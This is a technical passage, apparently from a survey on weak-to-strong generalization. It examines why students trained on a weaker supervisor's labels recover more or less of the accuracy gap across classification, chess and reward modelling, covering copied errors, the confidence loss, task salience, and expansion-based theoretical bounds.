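
1. A student surpasses its supervisor to the extent that it fails to copy the supervisor's errors.
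2. Larger students copy fewer errors.
3. Larger students therefore recover more of the accuracy gap.

The conclusion holds for the original classification tasks but not for chess, where PGR fell as students got larger, or for reward modelling, where PGR barely changed.

### What agreement measures

Agreement is the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. In the invented case from earlier, the supervisor answers 1,400 of 2,000 yes/no test questions correctly and the student answers 1,560 correctly. Their answers might overlap like this:

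| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student agrees | 1,330 | 370 |
| Student disagrees | 70 | 230 |

Agreement is 1,700 out of 2,000, or 85%. The student corrects 230 of the supervisor's answers and spoils 70, so it comes out 160 questions ahead, which is the 8-point gain. On any two-way task,

gain = share of questions corrected − share of questions spoiled.

A student therefore needs to keep the supervisor's correct answers as well as avoid its errors. A student that reversed a random tenth of its supervisor's answers would correct about 60 wrong answers and spoil about 140 right ones, and end up 4 points worse. Burns and colleagues saw something similar when they added random noise to the weak labels. Students copied the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. Stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to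 stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, didn't help much either. These were preliminary trials with little tuning, but they suggest that copying less helps only if the student is selective about which answers it rejects.

With naive finetuning, agreement between student and supervisor was high on all three task families and at every model size, often well above the supervisor's accuracy. When agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, the student must share some of the supervisor's errors. In the table, the supervisor answers 1,400 questions correctly and the student agrees with it on 1,700, so they share at least 300 mistakes.

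Agreement between student and supervisor fell as students grew larger in classification, chess and reward modelling. Burns and colleagues split the classification and reward-modelling results by whether the supervisor was right, and in classification agreement fell especially steeply where the supervisor was wrong. They call the decline surprising, since larger models have more capacity to reproduce the supervisor's labels, which is what they are trained to do. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) found a much smaller decline in another set of models, from 0.90 to 0.87 under its baseline method.

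The split has a weakness on two-way tasks. When the supervisor is wrong, the only other answer is the correct one, so any student that gets the question wrong agrees with the supervisor's mistake, whether or not it copied the supervisor. If larger students repeat fewer mistakes, that means only that they get more of those questions right, as larger models would even if they had never seen a weak label.

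A study can separate copied mistakes from mistakes the student would have made anyway by looking at questions that the ceiling model gets right. Goel and colleagues found that their students gave the supervisor's wrong answer on 28% of such questions. These errors are much more likely to have been copied than errors the ceiling model also makes, but the students were all of similar size, so the figure doesn't show whether larger students copy less.

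### One trend in agreement, three trends in PGR

Agreement fell on all three task families, while PGR rose on one, fell on another and stayed flat on the third. The fall in agreement can't by itself explain why PGR changed differently across the families.

An obvious reply is that the ceiling also rises with student size, and at a different rate on each task. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, a small student 66% and a large student 69%, and that the small student's ceiling is 75%. The large student's PGR depends entirely on its own ceiling:

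| Large student's ceiling | Small student's PGR | Large student's PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 40% | 50% |
| 82.5% | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 40% | 30% |

The same improvement in the student can therefore produce all three trends. But this explanation doesn't fit the chess results very well. With the smallest supervisors, the chess students' accuracy was roughly flat, so they copied less without gaining more.

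Chess allows this because a student can replace one wrong move with another. A typical position has dozens of legal moves, and usually only one solves the puzzle, so most departures from a wrong move could also be wrong. On a yes/no task, every departure from a wrong label is a correction. Alternatively, larger students may also have abandoned more of the supervisor's good moves. Burns and colleagues report only the total agreement for chess, so either explanation could be true.

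On reward modelling, a flat PGR means the gain grew in proportion to the accuracy gap, which is compatible with the reply. But the students seem to have repeated most of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues plot agreement on those mistakes on an axis from 70% to 100% for reward modelling and from 40% to 100% for classification.

Errors in the answer key probably explain some of this. Even the best reward models disagreed with the raters on more than a quarter of comparisons. If a rater chose the worse reply, a supervisor that prefers the better one is marked wrong, and a good student should be marked wrong too. High agreement on mistakes is therefore weaker evidence of copying here than on a task with an accurate answer key.

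The explanation needs three more quantities: how many of the student's departures from wrong labels are correct, how many right answers it replaces with wrong ones, and how fast the ceiling rises. All three vary by task, and the decline in agreement doesn't explain any of them.

### Overfitting to the weak labels

Copying builds up during training. In reward modelling, students close in size to their supervisors usually improved until the end of training, while those much larger than their supervisors often got worse within a single pass over the data.

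The students must have learned general habits of the supervisor, including some that lead to wrong answers, rather than memorizing individual training examples as in the usual kind of overfitting. They had seen each comparison at most once, and the decline showed up on test comparisons they had never seen.

Larger students may copy less, but copying still does the most visible damage at wide gaps because these students start with much more ability that the supervisor lacks, and so have more to lose. A large student can finish training with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than a small student, but still more than it had at its best point during training.

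Stopping training at the best point raises performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on classification. These gains estimate how much the student loses by overfitting to the supervisor's errors. Both are slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. The gain on reward modelling is too small for overfitting to be the main reason for the poor results there.

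Yao and colleagues used Pythia-70M to supervise three larger Pythia models on harmlessness preferences. The supervisor was the least accurate model in the series but also the best calibrated. As the number of passes increased, the students became less accurate and better calibrated. A general deterioration would be unlikely to improve calibration, so the students probably lost accuracy by becoming more like their supervisor.

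But copying can't be the whole cause in every case. The largest GPT-2 student in the same study scored below its supervisor, while a perfect copy would have matched it. That student must have changed more of the supervisor's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

If copying errors harms students, removing wrong labels should help, and it did in the mathematics experiments by Shi and colleagues. For the DeepSeek pair on grade-school word problems, dropping the questions the supervisor answered inconsistently raised PGR from 51% to 83%. Beyond some point, though, stricter filtering made students worse even as the labels became more accurate. The strictest filter lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, so the students had few hard problems left to learn from.

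### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues' best method for classification keeps all the labels but lets the student hold to its own answers. For a yes/no question x, let f(x) be the student's current probability of "yes" and w(x) the weak label. Let h(x) be the student's probability rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold and to 0 if it isn't. CE(p, q) is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is smallest when the prediction p equals the target q. The confidence loss is

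(1 − α) × CE(f(x), w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), h(x)).

This is the same as ordinary training with a blended target,

(1 − α) × w(x) + α × h(x).

The weight α starts at zero and increases over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the weak label is 0.3, a mild "no", while a large student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Naive finetuning pulls the student towards 0.3 and so towards the opposite answer. With α at 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5, the target is

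0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825.

The student becomes slightly less confident but keeps its answer. If its confidence had started at 0.6, training would have raised it towards 0.825, away from the weak label.

Once α reaches 0.5, the target for a question never favors the opposite of the student's current answer. Weak labels can then reverse that answer only indirectly, through training on other questions. The labels therefore have most of their influence early in training, while α is small. After that, the method depends on whether the student's own answers are better than the supervisor's, which is more likely when the capability gap is wide.

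Without a carefully chosen threshold, a student could satisfy the added term by confidently answering "yes" to everything. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which makes sense because they had balanced the datasets. This is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, so it doesn't carry over to chess moves.

The confidence loss raised median PGR on classification from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive finetuning. It also gave no benefit or lowered performance on some datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels.

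Students agreed with the supervisor considerably less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of its mistakes. In a few cases, they matched the correct answers more often than they matched the supervisor, even though they had trained only on the supervisor's labels. Overfitting also did less harm with the confidence loss. At wide capability gaps, stopping training at the best point, rather than at one chosen using weak labels, added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with about 15 under naive finetuning.

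PGR more than tripled when the loss was changed to discourage copying, while the models and labels stayed the same. This is fairly strong evidence that copied errors were limiting large students on classification. However, the new loss also makes the student's predictions more extreme, which may itself help. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, derive a bound in which more confident student predictions favour a gain over the supervisor.

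The loss has helped little in other settings. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement for GPT-2 students on harmlessness preferences, with α at only 0.2, and EleutherAI found weak evidence of a small benefit on classification with its much smaller models. The loss did not work on OpenAI's own preference data. If copying were the main obstacle for those reward models, a method that reduces copying should have helped them too. The students' confident answers about preferences may have been no better than the supervisor's, in which case keeping them would achieve little.

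### Same accuracy, different mistakes

A weaker supervisor makes more mistakes and also different ones, so the number of wrong labels and their pattern usually change together. Burns and colleagues ran several experiments that held the number fixed and changed only which examples were wrong.

The simplest experiment used *SciQ*, a dataset of science questions. The team ran the questions through a mid-sized model and recorded its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. The supervisors were linear classifiers that could use only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 numbers. The student was a linear classifier that could use the whole list, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly. It came close to doing so and hardly improved on its supervisors.

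The team then took correct labels and flipped some at random until the accuracy matched each supervisor's. This time, students became far more accurate than their labels. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, about 70% are still right in any large group of similar questions, and nothing in the questions predicts which labels are wrong. The student therefore fits the labels best by giving the correct answers.

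A third version combined the two by randomly flipping some of the 300-number supervisor's labels. Students reached about the accuracy that supervisor had before the flips, so they had filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

Burns and colleagues repeated the idea with finetuned language models on three classification datasets. Besides the real supervisor's labels, they made five artificial sets with the same error rate. The wrong labels fell on:

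- random examples
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the ceiling model was least sure
- the examples that the ceiling model got right most confidently.

PGR varied widely between these sets even though each had the same share of wrong labels, so label accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a student will do. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

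Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that under squared error, a linear student copies the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a line to every prompt that gave the weak label as someone's opinion and asked what the student thought. The student could fit its training labels perfectly by repeating the opinion. Across nine classification datasets, average PGR under naive finetuning was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the unaltered tasks. With the confidence loss, it was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the unaltered tasks, though the loss still helped on several datasets. The confidence loss probably did so badly because students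 learned early in training to repeat the opinion, and the loss then reinforced those answers.

These experiments are better evidence than the agreement trend because they vary how easy the errors are to copy while keeping the task and the number of errors the same. They show that easily copied errors can eliminate the gain. This is relevant to Burns and colleagues' warning that future models may imitate their supervisors more easily.

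### The missing measurements for chess and preferences

All of these tests used classification datasets. Nobody seems to have measured how easily a student can learn the errors of a chess supervisor or a reward model, so it is unclear whether error structure explains the differences between the task families.

A student might copy its supervisor's errors if they are systematic. For example, a small reward model might favour longer replies, and a larger one trained on its labels could quickly learn the same preference. A weak chess model might take any piece it can, and its student could learn to do the same. If the supervisor's errors are close to random, they should do the student little harm. These are guesses, and the published results don't favour any of them.

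A team could run the missing experiment with few resources. It would keep a reward-modelling supervisor's error rate but move the errors to random comparisons, then train the same students on the new labels. If PGR rose from 10% to the levels seen on classification, the supervisor's particular mistakes would be the main problem. If it stayed near 10%, the cause would have to lie elsewhere, for example in how well the student already represents preferences. For chess, the team could replace each of the supervisor's wrong moves with a random wrong move and check whether PGR still falls as students get larger.

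Such a test needs correct answers. Li and Cai show that researchers can't determine how much of a supervisor's error a student will inherit, even with unlimited unlabelled data, because the same weak labels are compatible with different sets of correct answers. In one of their examples, the same supervisor and student produce a gain under one set and a loss under another. Researchers already have the correct answers for chess puzzles and recorded preferences.

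## What the student already knows from pretraining

A student may also beat its supervisor because pretraining has already given it a clear internal representation of the task, so it hardly needs the labels. Burns and colleagues call such a task salient to the student. If this explanation is right, gains should be larger on tasks the student represents well than on tasks it represents poorly, even when the supervisors are equally good.

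This explanation can easily become circular. Reward models recovered little of the accuracy gap, so one could conclude that preferences aren't salient, and then give low salience as the reason for the low recovery. To avoid this, researchers have to measure salience without weak labels and check whether it predicts PGR. Burns and colleagues list a good definition of salience among their open questions, but there are several possible measures:

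| Measure | Sign of high salience | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The untrained model does the task from instructions or a few examples | The model may know the answer but express it badly |
| Linear probe | A simple classifier finds the answer in the model's activations | It misses knowledge stored in a more complicated form |
| Label-free training | The model works out the labels for itself | It may settle on a different concept |
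| Information learned | A few bits from correct labels are enough | It requires correct labels |
| Amount of pretraining | Gains appear as pretraining proceeds | Many other things about the model change too |

### Prompting

Burns and colleagues prompted their models on seven of the classification datasets, three about ethics and the rest about science, reading and social situations. Each prompt described the task and told the model to respond with 1 or 0, and a second version added five labelled examples. Most model sizes did poorly with both versions, but accuracy rose sharply for the largest models. With five correctly labelled examples, the largest models were competitive with finetuned models on many of the tasks.

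By this measure, classification tasks are more salient to larger models, and PGR on these tasks also rises with student size. The prompts in this comparison contained no weak labels, so the argument isn't circular.

The team then took the five example labels from a weak supervisor. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels and improved with better supervisors. Small students did much worse this way than after finetuning. The largest students matched or beat naive finetuning, though finetuning with the confidence loss was still generally better. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, all five of its labels will be right only about 17% of the time. Five such labels can't teach a model much science, so the largest students must have known most of the answers already.

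However, the written instructions gave the student much of the information it would normally have to get from weak labels. The result shows that a large student can do the task once someone has described it, but leaves open whether a handful of weak labels is enough to identify the task.

Prompting can also badly underestimate what a model knows. In the chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, every model scored 0% before finetuning, yet some students came within two points of their ceilings after training on mostly wrong labels. Prompting can overestimate knowledge too. Burns and colleagues suspect that it benefits more than finetuning when a model has seen similar questions in pretraining, which is very likely for simple science questions.

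A student that outscores its supervisor before training starts with a positive PGR, so it is better to compare prompted accuracy with recovery measured from the untrained student's score.

### Linear probes

If a linear probe can find the correct answers in a frozen model's activations, the model represents them in an accessible form, even if it can't express them when prompted. Burns and colleagues trained probes on the final activations of the strong model and averaged the results over some of the classification datasets:

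| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the pretrained model, with correct labels | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Finetuning on correct labels | 82% |

The pretrained model thus represents much, but not all, of each task linearly. Finetuning on weak labels closes 60% of the distance between the other two results, so it makes the correct answers easier to read from the activations even though many of the labels are wrong.

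The 78% is also noticeably higher than the accuracy of the finetuned student's answers, so some of the ability that weak supervision seems to have left unused is still present in the student's activations. Copied errors may affect the student's output more than its internal representation of the task.

Only the 72% probe accuracy measures salience before weak supervision. The 78% is partly a result of that supervision, so using it to explain the student's gain would be circular. The experiment also lacks a control in which the student first trains on the same questions with random labels. If a probe then scored 78% too, exposure to the questions, rather than the weak labels, would explain the improvement.

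Another experiment kept the supervisor and student frozen and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. Accuracy followed broadly the same pattern across model sizes as it did with full finetuning. This training could not change the students' representations, so larger students must start with more useful representations of these tasks. Full finetuning still gave better results.

Burns and colleagues report probe results only for classification. Comparable scores for chess and reward modelling would show whether pretrained models represent those tasks less clearly.

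### Learning a task without a supervisor

If a model can work out the correct labels without any supervisor, the task must be highly salient to it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method that gives a direct test. It searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds coherent, using the score

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

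The first term is high when the model can predict each label yᵢ from its question xᵢ and the rest of the labelled set. The second penalizes logical errors, such as marking two different answers to one sum as correct. Without this penalty, the method could give every example the same label. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. The model then learns from the finished set.

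The team tested Llama 3 models on judging mathematical solutions, spotting common misconceptions and choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Even with a carefully optimized prompt, the untrained models often did no better than chance. The label-free method matched training on correct labels for the mathematics and misconceptions tasks. On the misconceptions task, the 70B model came closer than the 8B model to the result with correct labels, which again suggests that salience increases with size.

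On chatbot replies, the model's own labels worked better than crowdworkers' labels. This comparison favours the model somewhat, because each training item had only one crowdworker's label while the test used the majority vote of four people. Still, it shows that human preferences can be salient to a large pretrained model, so the low PGR of OpenAI's reward models can't be explained by preferences being obscure to language models in general.

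Results also depend on how researchers query the model. In a trial described earlier, the immediate preferences of the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet were too weak to correct many labels. But when Wen and colleagues used their method to label 5,000 preference pairs with the same model, a chatbot trained on the resulting reward model scored about as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels.

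The method failed on a task designed to defeat it. The researchers always counted the poem containing the word "sun" as the better of two, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Llama 3 70B did no better than guessing. It surely represents the word "sun", but it had no indication that the word was relevant.

A student given weak labels for this task would probably learn the rule quickly, because most labels would favour poems with that word. PGR could then be high on a task that a label-free test classifies as not salient. A student may represent a concept without taking it to be the task, and weak labels can help it identify the task even when they are too poor to teach it the concept.

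### Counting the bits

Eliciting an ability should take less information than teaching one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) turns this idea into a measure. The model predicts each training label before learning from it, and the cost of a label is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. The measure adds up these costs and subtracts what the same labels would cost under the finished model:

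excess description length = cost while learning − cost under the final model.

Suppose a model starts by guessing on 1,000 yes/no questions, a loss of one bit per label, and ends up giving every correct answer a probability of 0.95, a loss of 0.074 bits. If it reaches that level after ten questions, its total loss is about 9 bits higher than if it had started there. If it improves slowly and averages half a bit per label over all 1,000 questions, the difference is about 426 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but the faster learner probably had the ability already.

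*Bits That Count* applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level, and a single example was sometimes enough to reach much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of trainable parameters instead. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the difference between pretrained and finetuned performance.

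These measures suit the weak-to-strong question well because they use correct labels and don't depend on the supervisor. A team could compute the excess for classification, chess and preference data with the same student, then check whether the tasks with the lowest values have the highest PGR. They would need to account for the answer format, because learning to write a valid chess move also adds bits.

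### Making preferences more salient

Measuring salience can only show that it correlates with PGR. Deliberately raising it better tests whether it causes larger gains. Burns and colleagues tried this on reward modelling by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the dataset, which they call generative finetuning. They got the idea from earlier work in which a language model trained on online reviews developed a clear internal representation of sentiment without sentiment labels.

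The student was trained on every reply, including those that raters ranked worst, but not on the ratings. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model had the same extra training. It also rose when the supervisor had the extra training, so the benefit doesn't depend on the student having an advantage over its supervisor. Combining generative finetuning with stopping when performance on correct labels was best raised PGR to the 30–40% mentioned earlier.

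This is the best evidence that salience matters for reward modelling, because the student recovered more without any improvement in the weak labels. But some replies in the text came from people or stronger models, so the student could also have learned from them what good replies look like. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only. They didn't measure salience before and after the extra step, for example with a probe, so its increase is an assumption.

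### Chess: the likely move and the best move

On chess, larger models are more accurate when prompted before finetuning, but their PGR is lower. If prompted accuracy measures salience, this contradicts the simple claim that a more salient task gives a higher PGR.

Some large chess students performed worse after training on weak labels than before it. They clearly had useful chess ability already, but the training suppressed some of it instead of bringing out more.

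Copying a supervisor's errors isn't the only obstacle, since models trained on correct labels can also fail to improve on the hardest puzzles. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on easy puzzles with correct labels, capping the difficulty rating at values from 800 to 1300. These models beat the same models without finetuning on the full test set, and often on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, however, they did about as well or slightly worse.

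The games in the pretraining data offer a possible explanation. A model that predicts their moves well has learned what a strong club player would probably do, which is not always the best move. Under the standard Elo formula, an 1800-rated player has about a 97% chance of solving a puzzle rated 1200 but only a 24% chance of solving one rated 2000. (This assumes that the games and puzzles use comparable ratings, and a puzzle's rating covers the whole solution rather than just the first move.)

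On easy puzzles, the likely move and the best move are usually the same, so correct labels fit both "play what a good player would play" and "play the best move". Training on these labels therefore does little to shift a student from the first task to the second. The two tasks differ on hard puzzles, where the student gets no supervision.

Weak supervision could have the same problem. A weak chess supervisor probably gets mostly easy puzzles right, so its correct labels don't distinguish the two tasks, and its labels for hard puzzles are mostly wrong. Its students would become more reliable on moves they were already likely to find. Training on correct labels for all puzzles could bring out more of what a model already knows, and the amount would grow with the model's ability. Student accuracy would then stay fairly flat while the ceiling rose, as in the original experiments.

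This account fits the results, but nobody has confirmed it. Burns and colleagues could test it with their existing models by reporting the gain separately for each range of puzzle ratings. If the account is right, larger students should gain mostly on easy puzzles and fall furthest short of the ceiling on hard ones.

Easy examples seem to work better on classification. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty, trained students on the easiest 30% or 50% with correct labels, and found that the students generalized very well to harder questions. Noise in the rankings may have let some hard questions into the easy group. When they defined difficulty by which models could answer a question, training only on easy questions usually lowered accuracy, although large models often still did well. Easy examples may work because an easy science question already makes it clear that the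 task is to give the correct answer.

### Gains over the course of pretraining

If weak labels elicit what a student learned in pretraining, a student with too little pretraining shouldn't benefit from them. One group of researchers tested this by repeating weak-to-strong training on checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The supervisors were models of about 1 billion parameters from the same families.

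The students learned to choose the more helpful or the more harmless of two replies. The researchers divided each dataset into three sets of 4,000 comparisons, one with correct labels for training the ceiling models, one for the supervisor to label and one for testing. Each model trained on its set once, and the weak-to-strong curves are averages of five runs.

In both families and on both datasets, the earliest students did poorly. Accuracy then rose above the supervisor's and eventually levelled off, though it kept fluctuating. The researchers call this a phase transition but also describe the improvement as progressive, so there may be no sharp threshold.

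Much of the change happened very early. For Pythia, the failures occur at roughly the first 15 checkpoints. Its developers saved many checkpoints near the start of training, so the fifteenth comes after only 4,000 of 143,000 steps, about 3% of pretraining. These failures show that some pretraining is necessary. But every fully pretrained student in the experiments described so far is well past that stage, so the failures can't explain why those students recover more on one task than on another.

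The curves also show accuracy rather than PGR. A barely pretrained model would presumably do badly even with correct labels, and could score below the supervisor. We would then learn little about the effect of weak labels from its failure to beat the supervisor.

The researchers also compared student accuracy with the accuracy of a linear probe over the first 50 checkpoints. Probe accuracy explained 44% to 90% of the variation in student accuracy. For Pythia, it was a much better predictor than the model's ordinary evaluation loss, explaining 90% of the variation on harmlessness and 66% on helpfulness, compared with 26% and 37% for loss. For OLMo on helpfulness, probe accuracy and loss predicted student accuracy about equally well, at 44% and 45%.

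Such correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost any two abilities that improve early in pretraining and then level off will be correlated. The students also resemble probes, since the reported accuracies come from a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, although the researchers elsewhere describe the training as non-linear. If the classifier was the only part trained, the study compared two linear classifiers on the same model's activations, one trained on weak labels and the other on correct labels, and their scores would almost certainly be related.

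The researchers support the experiment with a theorem about a much simpler student, which has to find a single direction in a space with many dimensions. Pretraining gives it the direction along which the data vary most. The theorem assumes that this variation is detectable, that its direction is close enough to the one that defines the task, and that the supervisor's systematic bias and the learning rate are small enough.

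Under these assumptions, and ignoring a term that vanishes in very large spaces, the expected squared distance between the student and the correct direction is at most

m × (2 − 2τ) + (1 − m) × (7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²).

Here τ is the minimum correlation with the correct direction that pretraining must provide, and m is a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks during training. φ is the supervisor's bias, δ sets the learning rate, G limits the noise in each training step, and μ measures how strongly the training loss pulls the student towards the correct direction. As m shrinks, the student's starting position matters less and the supervisor's bias matters more.

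The bound guarantees that a well-pretrained student stays reasonably close to the correct direction, but not that it ends up closer than its supervisor. In simulations, students with a starting correlation of 0.1 never beat the supervisor, while those starting at 0.7 or above did. Very long training moved successful students back towards the supervisor's level of error. With a suitable learning rate, even a student that started further from the correct direction than its supervisor ended up closer.

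### What kind of knowledge the student needs

Salience could mean that the student already has the whole ability or only part of it. In the mathematical model of *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the task combines a hard, general skill with an easy, specialized one. The student learned the hard skill in pretraining, and its supervisor can teach only the easy one, but this is enough for the student to combine the two. Too much training on the weak labels can make the student forget the hard skill. Something similar may have happened to the chess students that fell below their untrained level after five passes over the data.

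Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that the student knows roughly where to look for the task but not exactly what it is. They represent each prompt and reply as a vector x with d dimensions, and the true reward as a sum over K tasks:

r*(x) = Σₖ rₖ*(θₖ · x).

Each task depends on one direction, θₖ. Pretraining gives the student a smaller subspace, Vₖ, that has s dimensions and contains this direction. For the target task, κ, the student must use weak labels to find θ_κ within V_κ. Pretraining might similarly give a reward model the features of a reply that could matter to people, but not how people weigh them.

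The main condition concerns the examples on which the student trains. If λ_κ is the share that comes from the target task's subspace, the theory requires

1 − λ_κ = o(s^(−1/2)).

The share of examples from outside the subspace must become negligible compared with 1/√s as the subspace's size s grows. The student then needs on the order of s^(3/2) examples, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the size of the full space. A student that knows a smaller subspace needs fewer labels, and in this precise sense prior knowledge makes a task easier to elicit.

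Awano and Suzuki suggest that generative finetuning helps because it concentrates the student on inputs from the target task. Their theory only loosely matches the reward-modelling experiment, because the student in the theory generates its own training inputs, while Burns and colleagues used a fixed set of comparisons.

The theory also doesn't explain how a student can beat its supervisor on the target task. It requires the supervisor's error to be small, at most on the order of 1/√s, and the error it guarantees for the student is never below the supervisor's. The student's advantage is that it learns the target direction while keeping its knowledge of other tasks, which the specialized supervisor lacks. PGR on the target task doesn't measure this advantage.

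The only experiments use synthetic data, with a 128-dimensional subspace of a 1,024-dimensional space. About 10% of the examples came from outside the subspace, close to 1/√128, or 9%. Student units that started out aligned enough with the target direction reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps. The proof also covers only the first layer of a two-layer network and a restricted class of reward functions.

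### Which task differences salience explains

Salience explains the classification trend fairly well. Larger models do better when prompted, their frozen representations support better students, and PGR rises with student size. These results are averages over several datasets, though, so they don't show whether PGR is highest on the datasets where the task is most salient to the student. Burns and colleagues could check this using the prompt and probe scores for each dataset.

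Salience is a promising explanation for the low PGR in reward modelling, but it has not been measured directly. Generative finetuning raised PGR, but there are no prompting or probe scores to show that OpenAI's preference data was less salient than the classification tasks before that finetuning. Without such scores, calling preferences "not salient" mostly restates the low PGR. More independent evidence comes from a method developed by Claude agents, which worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the untrained student was much weaker.

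Salience can explain the chess trend only if it means how clearly a model represents the best move, not competent play in general. Untrained accuracy doesn't separate the two, because a model can solve many puzzles by predicting what a good player would do. A probe could separate them on positions where the best move differs from the untrained model's most probable move. If larger models represent the best move no more clearly than smaller ones, low salience would help explain why they don't improve as students. If they represent it more clearly and PGR still falls, the cause must be the weak labels or the training.

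## Which properties of a task the theorems require

Differences in PGR between task families might also come from the examples themselves. Several theorems derive a gain from properties of the examples, such as whether similar ones have the same correct answer. Film reviews may have such a property that chess positions or preference pairs lack.

The theorems guarantee a good result on any task that meets their conditions, but students may also do well on tasks that don't.

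### Wrong labels and missing labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes pseudolabel correction, in which the student correctly answers examples that the supervisor labelled wrongly, from coverage expansion, in which the student correctly answers examples that the supervisor left unlabelled.

In the standard experiment the supervisor labels everything, so only correction matters. Coverage expansion matters when researchers discard labels, for example by training only on those the supervisor is confident about. Coverage expansion was also missing when chess models trained on correctly labelled easy puzzles failed to improve on the hardest ones.

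### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

The theory starts from a neighbourhood, a rule that assigns to each example x a set of similar examples. For text, these could be the fluent paraphrases of x, or the texts within some distance of x in a model's activation space.

Under the strict definition, a student is robust at x if it gives the same answer for x and all of x's neighbours. A looser definition allows different answers for a small share of the neighbours.

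Expansion describes how the supervisor's right and wrong labels mix. Take all the examples with the same correct answer, and let G be those the supervisor labelled correctly and B those it labelled wrongly. Expansion holds with constants c and q if, for every subset U that makes up more than a share q of G,

share of B that neighbours U > c × share of G that lies in U.

With c = 0.4, any half of the correctly labelled examples must neighbour more than 20% of the wrongly labelled ones. The theorem requires this only for subsets that a student of the given type could produce by answering some examples correctly and others incorrectly.

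In one of Lang and colleagues' illustrations, the supervisor is a rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". The rule mislabels a review that calls a film "an incredible burden" as positive, but correctly labels a paraphrase that calls it "a horrible burden" as negative. A student that learns from the paraphrase, and treats paraphrases alike, will also classify the original review as negative, despite its weak label.

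Expansion therefore depends on where the errors fall. If they fall at random, most wrongly labelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours. If they all fall on the longest prompts, most neighbours of a wrongly labelled example are also long and share its error. This fits the experiments in which Burns and colleagues varied where the errors fell. Students quickly learned errors on long prompts and largely ignored random ones.

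### The bound with numbers in it

For examples with a given correct answer, let α be the share that the supervisor labels wrongly, d the share on which the trained student disagrees with the weak labels, and ρ the share at which the student isn't robust. The main theorem of Lang and colleagues is

student's error ≤ 2α/(1 − 2α) × ρ + d + α × (1 − 1.5c).

The theorem requires α to be below one half and q to be below 0.75 × (1 − 2α). It also requires that the student disagree with the weak labels or fail to be robust on at most a fraction (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of examples.

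In the invented case from earlier, the supervisor was wrong on 30% of the questions and the student disagreed with it on 15%. Suppose these rates hold for both "yes" and "no" questions, c is 0.4 and the student is robust everywhere. The limit on disagreement is then 26.5%, which the student easily meets, and its error is at most

0.15 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.27.

The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 3 points over the supervisor, which is a PGR of 15%. The student's actual gain was 8 points. If c drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the guarantee disappears because the bound on the student's error rises to 36%, which is worse than the supervisor's error. The guarantee also disappears if c stays at 0.4 but the student isn't robust at 5% of the examples, which adds 7.5 points to the bound.

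The bound improves as the student agrees more with its supervisor, even though a perfect copy of the supervisor would gain nothing. But the bound also depends on the student's robustness, and a perfect copy can't be robust where correct and incorrect weak labels lie close together, because it has to give neighbouring examples different answers. A robust student can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without also getting some correctly labelled examples wrong.

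For unlabelled examples, the corresponding bound for a fully robust student is the larger of q and

(d − cα) / (c × (1 − 2α)).

In the same case, this is about 19%. It requires a different kind of expansion, in which the unlabelled examples have neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled examples.

### An estimate on film reviews

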